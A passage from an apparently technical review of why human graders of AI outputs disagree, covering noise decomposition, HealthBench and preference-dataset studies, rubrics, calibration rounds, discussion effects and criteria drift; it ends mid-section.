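*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes two judges who sentence the same ten offenders. One judge may give longer sentences on average, which the book calls level noise. The judges may also rank the ten cases differently, which is pattern noise, perhaps because one is harder on repeat offenders and the other on people who hurt vulnerable victims. Finally, a judge who is tired or in a hurry may give a different sentence than the same judge would when rested, which is occasion noise.

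Other accounts count occasion noise as a part of pattern noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) gives the relationship as

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

where system noise is the total. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, call the other part of pattern noise "stable". They imagine a doctor who once missed a serious diagnosis in a farmer and now refers every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram. That habit is stable pattern noise. If the same doctor is running late and dismisses another patient's chest pain as a muscle strain, that is occasion noise.

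Because the components of noise add as squares, removing one reduces the total by less than that component's size. Suppose that on a five-point scale, level noise is 0.5 points, stable pattern noise is 0.8 and occasion noise is 0.6. The total is √(0.25 + 0.64 + 0.36), or 1.12 points. Eliminating level noise, by removing all differences in strictness, would only reduce the total to 1.00.

Level noise is differing strictness under another name. Stable pattern noise covers taste, along with any habit of reading unclear requests in a particular way. Occasion noise covers slips and the close calls that a grader might decide differently tomorrow. A single score then has four parts:

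score = quality of the output + leniency of the grader + the grader's stable reaction to this output + effect of the occasion

If each grader on a panel grades every output once, we can estimate each output's quality by averaging over graders, and each grader's leniency by averaging over outputs. We can't separate a grader's taste for a particular output from random error, because we have only one grade from that grader for that output. If a grader gives a 2 where quality and leniency predict a 4, the two-point difference could come from dislike or carelessness, and the existing grades aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

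Having the same person grade the same output twice would separate their stable reaction from the effect of the occasion. The stable reaction is the same both times, so it cancels when one grade is subtracted from the other, and half the average squared difference estimates the occasion variance (0.36 in the example). This only works if graders have forgotten their first grade and have not changed their standards in the meantime.

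Calling disagreement between graders "noise" implies that it is error, and some of it may not be. Sibony and Sunstein themselves write that pattern noise "reflects the values, preferences, and tastes of individuals". Such differences between judges are unfair to defendants, but it's less obvious that two readers of a poem should suppress their tastes.

### How much strictness matters

Strictness is the easiest cause to remove, and its importance varies enormously between tasks. In HealthBench it hardly matters. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance of the physicians' pass-or-fail grades into three parts:

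| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician (some pass more responses than others) | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion (some are easier to meet than others) | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

They interpret the 81.8% as pattern noise plus occasion noise. That seems too high. Their model has no term for the individual response, so the remainder also includes differences in quality that physicians agree about. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the variance that two physicians don't share is half the rate at which they disagree, or 0.22 / 2 = 0.11. Strictness accounts for about 0.004 of this, so at most 0.106 of the remaining 0.148 can be pattern or occasion noise, and at least 28% of "everything else" is not disagreement.

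Even after the correction, differences in physicians' overall strictness account for only about 4% of the disagreement (0.0043 out of 0.11). Physicians differed more in how strict they were about particular criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for this, the share attributed to the criteria fell by about half.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) reports a very different result. Eight language models summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent speakers scored every summary from 1 to 5. The speakers' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Leaving aside differences between the models, differences in the speakers' overall strictness accounted for 29.1% of the variance in scores, and their differing reactions to particular sentences accounted for 22.9%. Another 32.6% was residual.

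Differences between the tasks could explain the gap. A physician deciding whether a response meets a written criterion has only two options and some guidance, while a grader deciding whether three well-chosen emojis deserve a 3 or a 4 has no comparable guidance. Three graders are also too few to show how much strictness varies among Bangla speakers in general, and one generous grader had a large effect on the figure.

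Even so, adjusting for strictness would not have made the three graders agree. Constant differences in strictness do not affect correlations, yet the correlations between pairs of graders were only 0.17 or 0.18. Part of the remaining disagreement came from differences in taste. Each additional emoji raised one grader's score by about 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, but had no clear effect on the third's.

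Simply subtracting each grader's average score is fair only if everyone graded outputs of similar quality. Otherwise a grader who happened to receive bad outputs looks strict. A standard solution is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates quality and strictness together from outputs that more than one person graded:

log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − ρ − τ<sub>k</sub>

The left side is the log odds that an output gets score k rather than the score just below it. These odds rise with the output's quality θ and fall with the criterion's difficulty δ and the grader's strictness ρ. The last term, the threshold τ<sub>k</sub>, describes how hard it is to reach score k from the score below. Giving each grader separate thresholds also accounts for graders who avoid the ends of the scale.

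Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied this version to scores that 15 trained graders had given to news summaries. On the raw averages, the model T5 came first among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Strict graders who preferred the middle of the scale had scored one of those two models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept, and they had no independent check that the new order was better, but the result shows that graders' strictness can change which model ranks first.

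Adjusted scores can still be far apart. Cong and colleagues used a similar model on SummEval, and its predictions of human scores had a typical error of 0.89 points on the five-point scale. Some of that error arises because the model gives each summary a single quality level, even though a summary can be fluent but irrelevant, so not all of it reflects disagreement. Large errors were most common for coherence and least common for relevance.

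### Taste and style in chat responses

The most detailed account of why people prefer different chat responses is the taxonomy of Zhang and colleagues. They developed it by reading 100 pairs from MultiPref and 100 from HelpSteer2 on which graders had disagreed. Three of them then independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset with one or more causes. The ten causes fall into four classes:

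| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
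| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160% for each dataset because a pair can have several causes. Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both. Refusals are a much more common cause in MultiPref, which includes requests from a dataset about harmful behaviour, so the mix of causes depends on what users ask for. The samples are also small. Even if the figures draw on all 150 pairs that the researchers read from each dataset, the 38% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

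One HelpSteer2 request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response introduced itself as a server designed to be robust and scalable. The other agreed to pretend and displayed the program's command prompt, as if waiting for a query. The user may have wanted a description in character or a working simulation, and graders who assumed different things would choose different responses. One more sentence in the request would probably have made clear which the user wanted.

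In a MultiPref example, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed factors to consider in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Because both address the same question, Zhang and colleagues attribute the graders' disagreement to verbosity. Some graders want help thinking the choice through, while others find an answer with six headings exhausting.

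Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preference, rather than grader error, explains most disagreements, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified requests influenced more than 75% of them. This figure calls for caution because the researchers inferred the causes from the requests and responses. They did not ask the graders for their reasons or test whether a shorter response would have changed anyone's mind. The taxonomy also has no category for inattentive graders, so a careless choice between a long and a short response could easily count as a disagreement over verbosity.

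The "errors" category, which refers to mistakes in the responses, combines graders who overlooked a mistake with graders who noticed it and considered it minor. Only those who overlooked it made a grading mistake. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) makes this distinction, separating true annotation errors from differing but valid labels.

Leaving out pairs where graders had only a slight preference is sensible for studying real differences of opinion, but it removes many of the close calls. A random sample of all disagreements would probably contain more pairs that were too similar for graders to choose between.

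The researchers also disagreed with each other about the causes. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. By the standards of content analysis, only the MultiPref alpha is high enough to support tentative conclusions. Verbosity and format seem to come up often, but the exact ranking of the rarer causes is not reliable.

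### Missing context

Differences in taste are hard to separate from disagreement caused by an underspecified request. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) treats preferred length, format and level of detail as context that a request may lack. By that standard, the necklace question was underspecified too, because the user could have asked for a short answer. The practical question is how much agreement improves when graders know more about the user.

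Malaviya and colleagues tested this with requests that language models had judged to need more context. Some graders saw only the request and two responses. Others also saw up to ten follow-up questions with answers, such as whether the person asking about coffee has hypertension. Three people judged each example, and agreement was the average share of them who chose the most popular verdict. For the same responses, it rose as follows:

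| Models compared | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% |

None of these increases was statistically significant, with 100 examples per comparison. Random guessing also scores high on this agreement measure. Three people guessing at random would reach about 63% if they chose each response and "tie" equally often, and 75% if they never called a tie. Agreement with context was therefore not far above guessing, and may not have been above it at all. The graders who saw the context also had to check whether each response satisfied every follow-up answer before choosing, so some of the improvement could come from working through a checklist.

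HealthBench provides more data but no experiment. Physicians had separately tagged requests as involving reducible uncertainty (missing context or ambiguous wording) or only irreducible uncertainty (the medicine itself is unclear). Borgohain and Mariathas compared these tags with physician disagreement across 8,526 cases. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the approximate number of cases on which physicians disagreed.

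| Uncertainty in the request | Cases | Disagreement rate | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 360 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 318 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 958 |

The probability that graders disagree is 28% when information is missing and 13.2% when there is no uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement are about 2.55 times as high when information is missing. For genuine medical ambiguity, the odds ratio is 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), which shows no sign of an effect, though a modest one remains possible.

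Physicians don't disagree more where medicine has no clear answer, possibly because they can all agree that a response should admit the uncertainty. But when the request leaves out the patient's age or symptoms, they have to decide whether the response should ask for them, cover several possibilities or make an assumption. Which choice seems right depends on what each physician imagines about the patient.

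The comparison does not prove that missing information caused the extra disagreement. Responses to requests that lack context may also have been graded on different criteria, such as whether the response asked for more information, the subject HealthBench physicians disagreed on most. A better test would be to add the missing details and have physicians grade again. Malaviya and colleagues found small gains, which is a reason not to expect a large improvement, although their requests were general and their graders were not physicians.

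### Borderline outputs

Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split over those in between. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the average pass rate. Physicians disagreed on only 1.9% of cases where this rate was above 94%, compared with 38.5% where it was below 50%. These figures show only that disagreement was lower for high-quality responses. The evidence that it was also lower for the worst responses comes from a fitted quadratic.

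Some of this effect is arithmetic. Whatever their reasons, two physicians chosen at random will disagree more often about a response that half of physicians would pass than about one that nearly all would pass. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledged the problem and repeated the analysis with a leave-one-out measure of quality. The effect remained, but its explanatory power (a pseudo-R², discussed below) fell from 8.3% to 3.0%.

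An inverted U would appear if physicians shared a standard but had trouble applying it near the boundary. It would also appear if they had different standards, because a middling response could satisfy one physician's standard and fail another's. Regrading could separate these explanations, because physicians unsure how to apply a shared standard would often change their grades on borderline responses, while those with different standards would mostly repeat theirs. However, no HealthBench physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20–40% of their residual, but this is a guess based on a different task, in which pathologists repeated only 53% of their own diagnoses of atypia.

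### Why nameable causes predict so little

The two main studies appear to conflict. Zhang and colleagues could name a cause for most disagreements, while Borgohain and Mariathas found that almost nothing they measured could predict one. Neither medical specialty nor response length helped. A model using simple features such as word counts ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model using numerical representations of the full text did slightly worse than guessing. Missing context and response quality were the best predictors, each with a pseudo-R² of about 3%.

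Much of the conflict arises because researchers asked different questions. Zhang and colleagues started with disagreements and looked for causes. Predicting disagreement also requires knowing how often the same causes are present when graders agree. Suppose the two responses differ noticeably in length in 40% of disputed pairs and in 40% of undisputed ones. Verbosity could still be the cause of many disputes, but the difference in length would not help predict them. Zhang and colleagues do not report how common their causes are among pairs on which graders agreed.

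A factor can be present in most disagreements yet predict disagreement poorly, as the HealthBench figures for missing context show. Requests tagged as having reducible uncertainty, meaning missing or ambiguous information, account for 958 of about 1,636 disagreements, or 59%. But physicians agreed on 72% of the cases with such requests, and the tag's pseudo-R² is only 3.4%.

The 3.4% is a pseudo-R², which measures how much a predictor improves the forecast for individual cases, though Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as the share of variance explained. It is a poor guide to how many disagreements could be avoided, so a cause can be worth fixing even if it is almost useless for prediction. If all requests with reducible uncertainty had the 13.2% disagreement rate of requests without uncertainty, there would be about 506 fewer disagreements, a reduction of 31%. This estimate assumes that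 missing information causes the whole difference, which is optimistic.

The tasks also differ. A person choosing between two chat responses can consider anything, including length, headings and tone. A HealthBench physician judges one response against one criterion, so most aspects of style should be irrelevant, and it is unsurprising that length did not predict disagreement there. The HealthBench data also include every disagreement between physicians, even on close calls, while Zhang and colleagues excluded many close calls from theirs.

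The methods may account for the rest. People reading a pair can notice that one response answers a different question, which a word count can't detect. They can also find a plausible explanation for a disagreement that was really a mistake. So the "over 75%" is best read as the share of fairly strong disagreements for which a careful reader can find a reason other than error. It probably overestimates how many would remain if the same people graded again, but without repeated grades from either study, we can't tell by how much.

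## Raising agreement with rubrics, training and discussion

Developers can try to raise agreement without knowing exactly why their graders disagree. They can replace an overall grade with narrower criteria, add context that a request lacks, change the scale, train graders on practice outputs, let them discuss their grades, or drop the outputs they still disagree on. Some of these steps prevent mistakes and misunderstandings, while others change the question or remove the evidence of disagreement. Kappa or alpha can rise in either case, so the rise alone doesn't show which happened.

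### Narrower criteria

Narrow criteria raise agreement by leaving graders less to weigh up. Two graders who give a medical answer a 3 and a 4 may have noticed the same error but disagreed about how much it matters. Asked only whether the answer contains an error, they would both say yes.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six physicians and 300 answers to real patients' questions. Three physicians graded each answer, once as a whole and once by judging a sample of six sentences. The agreement measure was Randolph's kappa, which assumes that a guessing grader picks every option equally often. The sentence column gives a range because the paper scored the sentence grades in two ways.

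| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

A physician can often check whether a sentence is medically correct without reading much around it, but its relevance depends on the question and the rest of the answer. The physicians reported that single sentences were harder to judge when context mattered. Grading sentence by sentence also took them about twice as long as grading whole answers (460 seconds per answer against 239), although grading only three sentences per answer would remove most of the extra time.

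The gain for correctness may be smaller than it looks. When graded by sentence, answers from the three sources (two models and human physicians) had average correctness scores of 0.98, 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. If we read these as pass rates, they average about 97%, and two physicians who each passed 97% of answers at random would agree about 94% of the time. On pass-or-fail grades, a Randolph's kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 corresponds to raw agreement of 94% to 95%, so the physicians may have agreed so often mainly because they passed nearly everything.

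Graders don't always agree more on narrow criteria. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people grading students' responses often agreed more on an overall score than on individual criteria, possibly because opposite disagreements on separate criteria cancelled out.

Narrow grades can also measure something different from an overall grade by the same people. The three specialists who scored InFoBench responses from 1 to 5 also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each response met each part of the instruction. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, ranked the responses by overall score and by share of requirements met, and found a Kendall's tau of only about 0.54 between the two rankings. The share counts every requirement equally, but a person giving an overall score may care about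 some far more than others.

People also disagree about which criteria a rubric should include. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three graders independently wrote rubrics for questions about business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two graders' rubrics for the same question differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average. On one case, the graders' scores ranged from 0% to 100%. If all three had used a rubric written by one of them, their scores would probably have been much closer, but the data would not have shown what the other two thought mattered.

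### More context and different scales

Adding context to a request has had little measured effect on agreement so far. Malaviya and colleagues found only small gains, which were not statistically significant. The developer also has to know the missing facts. If the developer makes them up, for example by supposing that the user has hypertension, graders may agree more, but only about what suits that imagined user.

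Examples of graded outputs can also clarify a rubric. When Huynh and colleagues added examples and context to an essay rubric and had GPT-4o grade each criterion separately, the correlation between its word-choice scores and the human scores rose from 0.44 to 0.55. The human graders had used only the original rubric, so this doesn't show that examples would make them agree more with one another.

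A more mechanical way to raise agreement is to use fewer grades. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled a model's responses on a five-level scale, and the paper reports their kappa as both 0.54 and 0.45. Merging the five levels into two raised it to 0.68. Bologna and colleagues similarly merged five levels into three, because the difference between "agree" and "partially agree" added variability without adding much information. This is reasonable if nobody will act on the finer distinction.

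The range of a numerical scale could also matter, even when the scales being compared allow equally fine distinctions. Li and colleagues had their twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three. The items came from six benchmarks, including some on toxicity and sentence similarity. The table shows the ICC on each scale. The single-person column is calculated from the panel's figure with the same conversion used for the MT-Bench and SummEval scores above.

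| Scale | Average of twelve people | One person | People's average against models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

The choice of scale hardly changes the panel's reliability, but it changes a single grader's by up to 0.08, which could matter to a developer who can afford only one grader per output.

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale on average, but say the best choice may depend on the task. For open-ended outputs, agreement between people and models was highest on the 0–5 scale for SummEval (0.58) and on the 0–10 scale for MT-Bench (0.57). These results come from only 25 items per benchmark, too few to support a general rule.

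### Training and calibration rounds

In a calibration round, graders independently grade a few practice outputs, compare their grades, discuss the differences and revise the guidelines. This can correct misreadings of the guidelines before they affect the real grades. It also shows the developer which instructions are unclear.

For *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), three computer-science students compared research ideas generated by language models. After a practice round, the researchers used the students' feedback to make the description of each score more concrete and add options for ties and invalid cases. In *Exposía* (2026), instructors who graded students' research proposals calibrated their grading every week during the semester. They graded the first proposals together and later discussed difficult cases.

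In *Automated Concern Extraction from Textual Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), six people followed a more formal version of this cycle, labelling one document at a time, discussing their disagreements and refining the guidelines until kappa exceeded 0.6. Their final kappas were 0.74 for one type of label and 0.78 for another. The task was to identify entities and interactions in technical requirements, which probably depends less on taste than grading advice or fiction does.

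A high final kappa doesn't show how much the training added, since untrained graders might have reached nearly the same figure. Stopping when kappa passes a threshold also tends to select rounds where agreement was high by chance, especially if each round covers only one document. A fairer test is to have the trained graders score new outputs independently and compare their agreement with that of people who received only the written guidelines.

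### Discussion after independent grading

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest before-and-after figures. Three experts scored summaries independently, then rechecked their largest disagreements. If any two scores differed by more than two points, all three experts rechecked theirs, unless two of the scores were within a point of each other, in which case only the third expert did. While rechecking, the experts could see one another's first-round scores.

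Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71, which means observed disagreement roughly halved, from 59% to 29% of the level expected by chance.

The procedure targeted the disagreements that affected alpha most. This version of alpha squares the difference between each pair of scores. Suppose three experts give a summary 5, 5 and 2. The squared differences are 0, 9 and 9, which total 18. If the third expert changes the 2 to a 4, the total falls to 2, a drop of almost 90%. Alpha can therefore rise sharply even if the experts leave most of their scores unchanged.

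Whether the revised scores were better depends on why the experts changed them. An expert who gave a 5 for factual consistency may have missed a false statement, and a colleague's 2 would be a good reason to look again. But another expert may have had a defensible reason for giving a 2 for relevance and changed it because two colleagues disagreed. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that seeing the other scores could pull the experts towards the first-round average, and encouraged them to remain critical and discuss contested summaries.

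The reliability of the final scores still differed widely across the four qualities. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) estimated the reliability of a single expert at 0.90 for consistency, 0.73 for fluency, 0.56 for coherence and 0.45 for relevance. Looking again would plausibly help most with consistency, because graders can check it directly against the article. But these figures cover only the second round, so they can't show how much agreement on each quality improved.

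An experiment could test whether graders who revise outlying scores are correcting mistakes or deferring to colleagues. One group would recheck their outlying scores without seeing anyone else's, while another would see their colleagues' scores first. If both groups revised their scores equally often and in the same direction, rechecking would explain the change. If only the second group moved towards the majority, deference would be more likely, although seeing other scores might also have helped them notice something they had missed. Asking graders to point to the evidence for each revision would help to distinguish the two.

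Studies should report agreement from both before and after graders discuss their ratings. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports only the pre-discussion figure, on the grounds that it reflects the rubric's own reliability. For SummEval, the first-round alpha of 0.41 is probably a better guide to how closely a new expert working alone would agree with one of the original three.

### Dropping contested outputs

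Removing the outputs on which graders disagree always raises raw agreement, but it doesn't make the graders more consistent. If two graders agree on 75 of 100 summaries and the developer drops the other 25, raw agreement rises from 75% to 100%.

With a larger panel, keeping only the unanimous cases can discard most of a dataset. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. Dropping the rest would also make an automated evaluator look better than it is, because the evaluator matched people's grades much better when people agreed with one another.

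Outputs that graders agree on are still useful for checking that an evaluator gets easy cases right, but not for measuring how it would perform on everything users ask. To remove defective requests, the developer could have people identify them before grading begins, so that legitimate requests aren't dropped because graders disagree about them.

### Writing criteria together with MultEval

Teams can also hold discussions before grading, while they are deciding on the criteria. In *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) built a web-based system to support these discussions. They first interviewed ten people who had worked in teams evaluating language models, four from industry and six from academia.

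In the interviewees' teams, subject experts typically supplied requirements, but developers or project leads decided which ones to use. One participant said that a team "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". Choosing requirements this way can easily produce high agreement but poor coverage, because the requirements that are hard for a model to check may be the ones experts care about most. Some subject experts also wanted to consult colleagues about unusual cases, but only after they had time to think alone.

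MultEval displays the criteria next to a set of outputs and marks which outputs pass. It can show dissimilar outputs first, so differences in interpretation come up early. Each team member can rewrite a criterion in a private workspace and see how the automated evaluator's grades change. The member then submits the new wording as a proposal, with examples attached. Colleagues comment and vote on the proposal, and an administrator accepts or rejects it. The system records each change and the role of the person who made it.

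It also suggests what kind of disagreement lies behind a proposal, using five categories from a theory of consensus building:

- meaning: the wording is ambiguous
- mental model: people expect a criterion to work differently
- information: people have different data or expertise
- goals: people want different outcomes
- taste: people have different value priorities

These categories of disagreement have different remedies. Clearer wording can settle a disagreement about meaning, and sharing data can settle one caused by different information. When people have different goals or values, somebody has to persuade the others, compromise or make a decision.

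Chiang and colleagues tried MultEval with four teaching experts, who wrote criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors. The experts worked alone for ten minutes, then together with MultEval for half an hour. They spent the first ten minutes together talking, mostly to merge their lists and agree on a vocabulary. After that they had few disagreements, and the administrator accepted proposals without further review.

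The experts found it harder to decide how specific a criterion should be, and they were unsure whether small changes in wording would affect the automated evaluator at all. They also disagreed about the administrator's authority. The software gave the administrator the final say, but the expert in that role considered it purely logistical.

The four experts shared a profession and an employer, and some had worked together, so a more varied team would probably disagree more. The trial also did not measure whether their grades agreed more afterwards. It is useful evidence about how teams write criteria, but it doesn't show that MultEval raises agreement.

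A separate test of the five categories shows how discussion can hide uncertainty. Two researchers independently classified 40 changes to criteria that a language model had proposed. Their alpha was 0.48 for meaning and 0.41 for goals, but only 0.07 for mental models, 0.05 for information and −0.09 for taste. They then discussed every difference until they agreed, and used the result as the gold label for testing an automated classifier. The classifier's best result was an alpha of 0.61, for information. The gold labels alone don't show that the researchers' initial agreement on that category was close to chance.

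### When agreement costs validity

A narrow grading question can leave out something important. Bologna and colleagues found that answers written by physicians scored 0.78 for correctness when graded as a whole and 0.99 when graded by sentence. They suspect that the whole-answer grades unfairly penalised these answers for being short. That may be right, but a short answer can also omit a fact that the patient needs, even if every sentence in it is true. Grading sentences one at a time would miss this omission, however well the graders agreed.

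*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether rubrics pick out better outputs. It prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work of three quality levels for 30 legal tasks. Fifty-one lawyers then scored outputs with expert-written rubrics on some tasks and chose between pairs of outputs on others. The output with the higher intended quality won 66.9% of the direct comparisons, but it had the higher rubric score in only 54.2% of cases (counting ties as half), barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

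The rubrics recovered the intended order poorly, partly because many criteria did not separate the outputs. When outputs from two quality levels were compared on a single criterion, they received the same score about three-quarters of the time. Graders can agree very closely on a criterion that nearly every output meets, but their scores on it do not show which output is better.

Length complicates this result, because the outputs of higher intended quality were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 further pairs after reversing which output in each pair was longer. They estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the direct comparisons' advantage over chance. If that applied to all the comparisons, the win rate without that share would be about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. The study is good evidence that these rubrics missed the intended differences, but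 weaker evidence that lawyers judge quality better without a rubric. Yang and colleagues also defend rubrics for audits, because a rubric, unlike a bare preference, shows why an output lost points.

Clarifying a rubric can lead evaluators to agree on the wrong interpretation. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used five language models as automated evaluators and identified the rubric clauses on which the models disagreed most. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human grades. On SummEval, alpha among the evaluators rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their correlation with the experts' scores stayed at about 0.50. Rewriting the same number of other clauses left alpha almost unchanged.

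Han and Kim's explanation is that an ambiguous clause can be read in several ways, and a rewrite may commit every evaluator to a reading the experts did not share. They suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human grades or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. Their experiment involved only models, but a manager who clarifies guidelines for human graders could make the same mistake.

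The main reply to these objections is that an organisation may need a single standard and be entitled to set it. For example, a hospital could require its chatbot to mention emergency services in every answer about severe chest pain, and a grader who finds this alarmist should still fail an answer that leaves it out. Training graders to agree is legitimate here, even if they would prefer different answers, because the evaluation checks compliance with the hospital's policy.

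This is a good defence as long as the hospital doesn't overstate the result. A 95% pass rate would show that most answers meet its standard, but not that patients find them helpful or that the standard is medically sound. The hospital would need other evidence for those claims, such as patients' judgments or a review by physicians who didn't help write the criteria. It should also keep a record of the graders' original disagreements. If half of them objected to a rule before training, the hospital should know that when it next reviews the rule, even if all of them now apply it the same way.

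## Criteria that change while a person grades

Training graders to apply a rubric assumes that somebody has already decided what belongs in it. People often revise that decision once they start grading. A developer might ask for thorough advice, read ten thorough answers and realise that half of them bury the main point. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this change in a person's grading criteria caused by grading outputs. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) had described something similar in people who sort emails or web pages into categories. That paper called it "concept evolution" and warned that it makes labels inconsistent.

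Other problems can make one person grade similar outputs differently. A careless grader misapplies a standard that hasn't changed and will usually admit the mistake, while a grader whose criteria have drifted will defend the new grade. Tired graders get worse during a session and recover after a break, but rest doesn't restore old criteria. Grades can also change because an update to the model has made its outputs better or worse. Mixing some old outputs into later batches helps to rule this out, because the update can't have affected the quality of those outputs.

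Automated evaluators need the same check, because a developer can change their standards by editing a prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated such a change by instructing an evaluator to give the lower score whenever it was undecided between two adjacent scores.

A developer who mistakes drift in a grader's criteria for carelessness may dismiss good graders. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) similarly argue in *Revolt* that unclear guidelines lead even honest workers to label inconsistently, a problem that screening for poor work doesn't fix.

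### The EvalGen study

Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automated evaluators, and watched nine practitioners use it. The participants, recruited through a Twitter post, all had experience building products with language models. They had up to 40 minutes to evaluate how well GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. They thought aloud as they worked, then answered questions for ten minutes.

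EvalGen used GPT-4 to suggest criteria, which participants could edit, delete or add to. They then graded outputs with a thumbs up or down while the tool turned their criteria into automated checks. Six participants asked for suggestions straight away, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded five to ten outputs before seeing suggestions. Some participants stopped after ten grades, and others continued for up to ten minutes.

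Five of the nine graders showed drift in two ways: they wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model tended to produce. Two of them had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

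Changing "all" to "most" can affect many grades. Suppose every output lists three entities, and each has a 90% chance of being a proper noun, independently of the others. Under "all", 0.9³, or about 73%, of outputs pass. Under "most", outputs with exactly one exception also pass. These make up 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or about 24%, of outputs, which raises the pass rate to about 97%.

One of these two participants twice mentioned giving an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing the output was bad. A test of self-consistency would have counted those grades in the participant's favour. High self-consistency can therefore hide drift if graders remember their earlier grades and feel bound by them.

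Participants who graded outputs before choosing criteria still refined their criteria as they graded more, and sometimes changed earlier grades. A participant outside the group of five, who was rethinking how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

The study has limits, some of which Shankar and colleagues acknowledge. It involved nine people and one short task, and they had little time to revise their criteria repeatedly. The task, extracting names from tweets, is also much less open-ended than giving advice or writing fiction. Every participant received suggestions from GPT-4, so some apparent drift may have been people discovering that the model's wording had never expressed what they wanted. And because nobody systematically regraded the same outputs, we can't tell from the study how many grades would have changed.

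### Judging the same material again

Two larger studies had people judge the same material twice, weeks apart. They help to separate lasting change from noise and fatigue, though neither was designed to replicate the EvalGen study.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence an adolescent. The labellers identified influence techniques and described the intentions, reactions and likely consequences in their own words. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then 174 or 175 others over two weeks, and finally the original 30 again from scratch.

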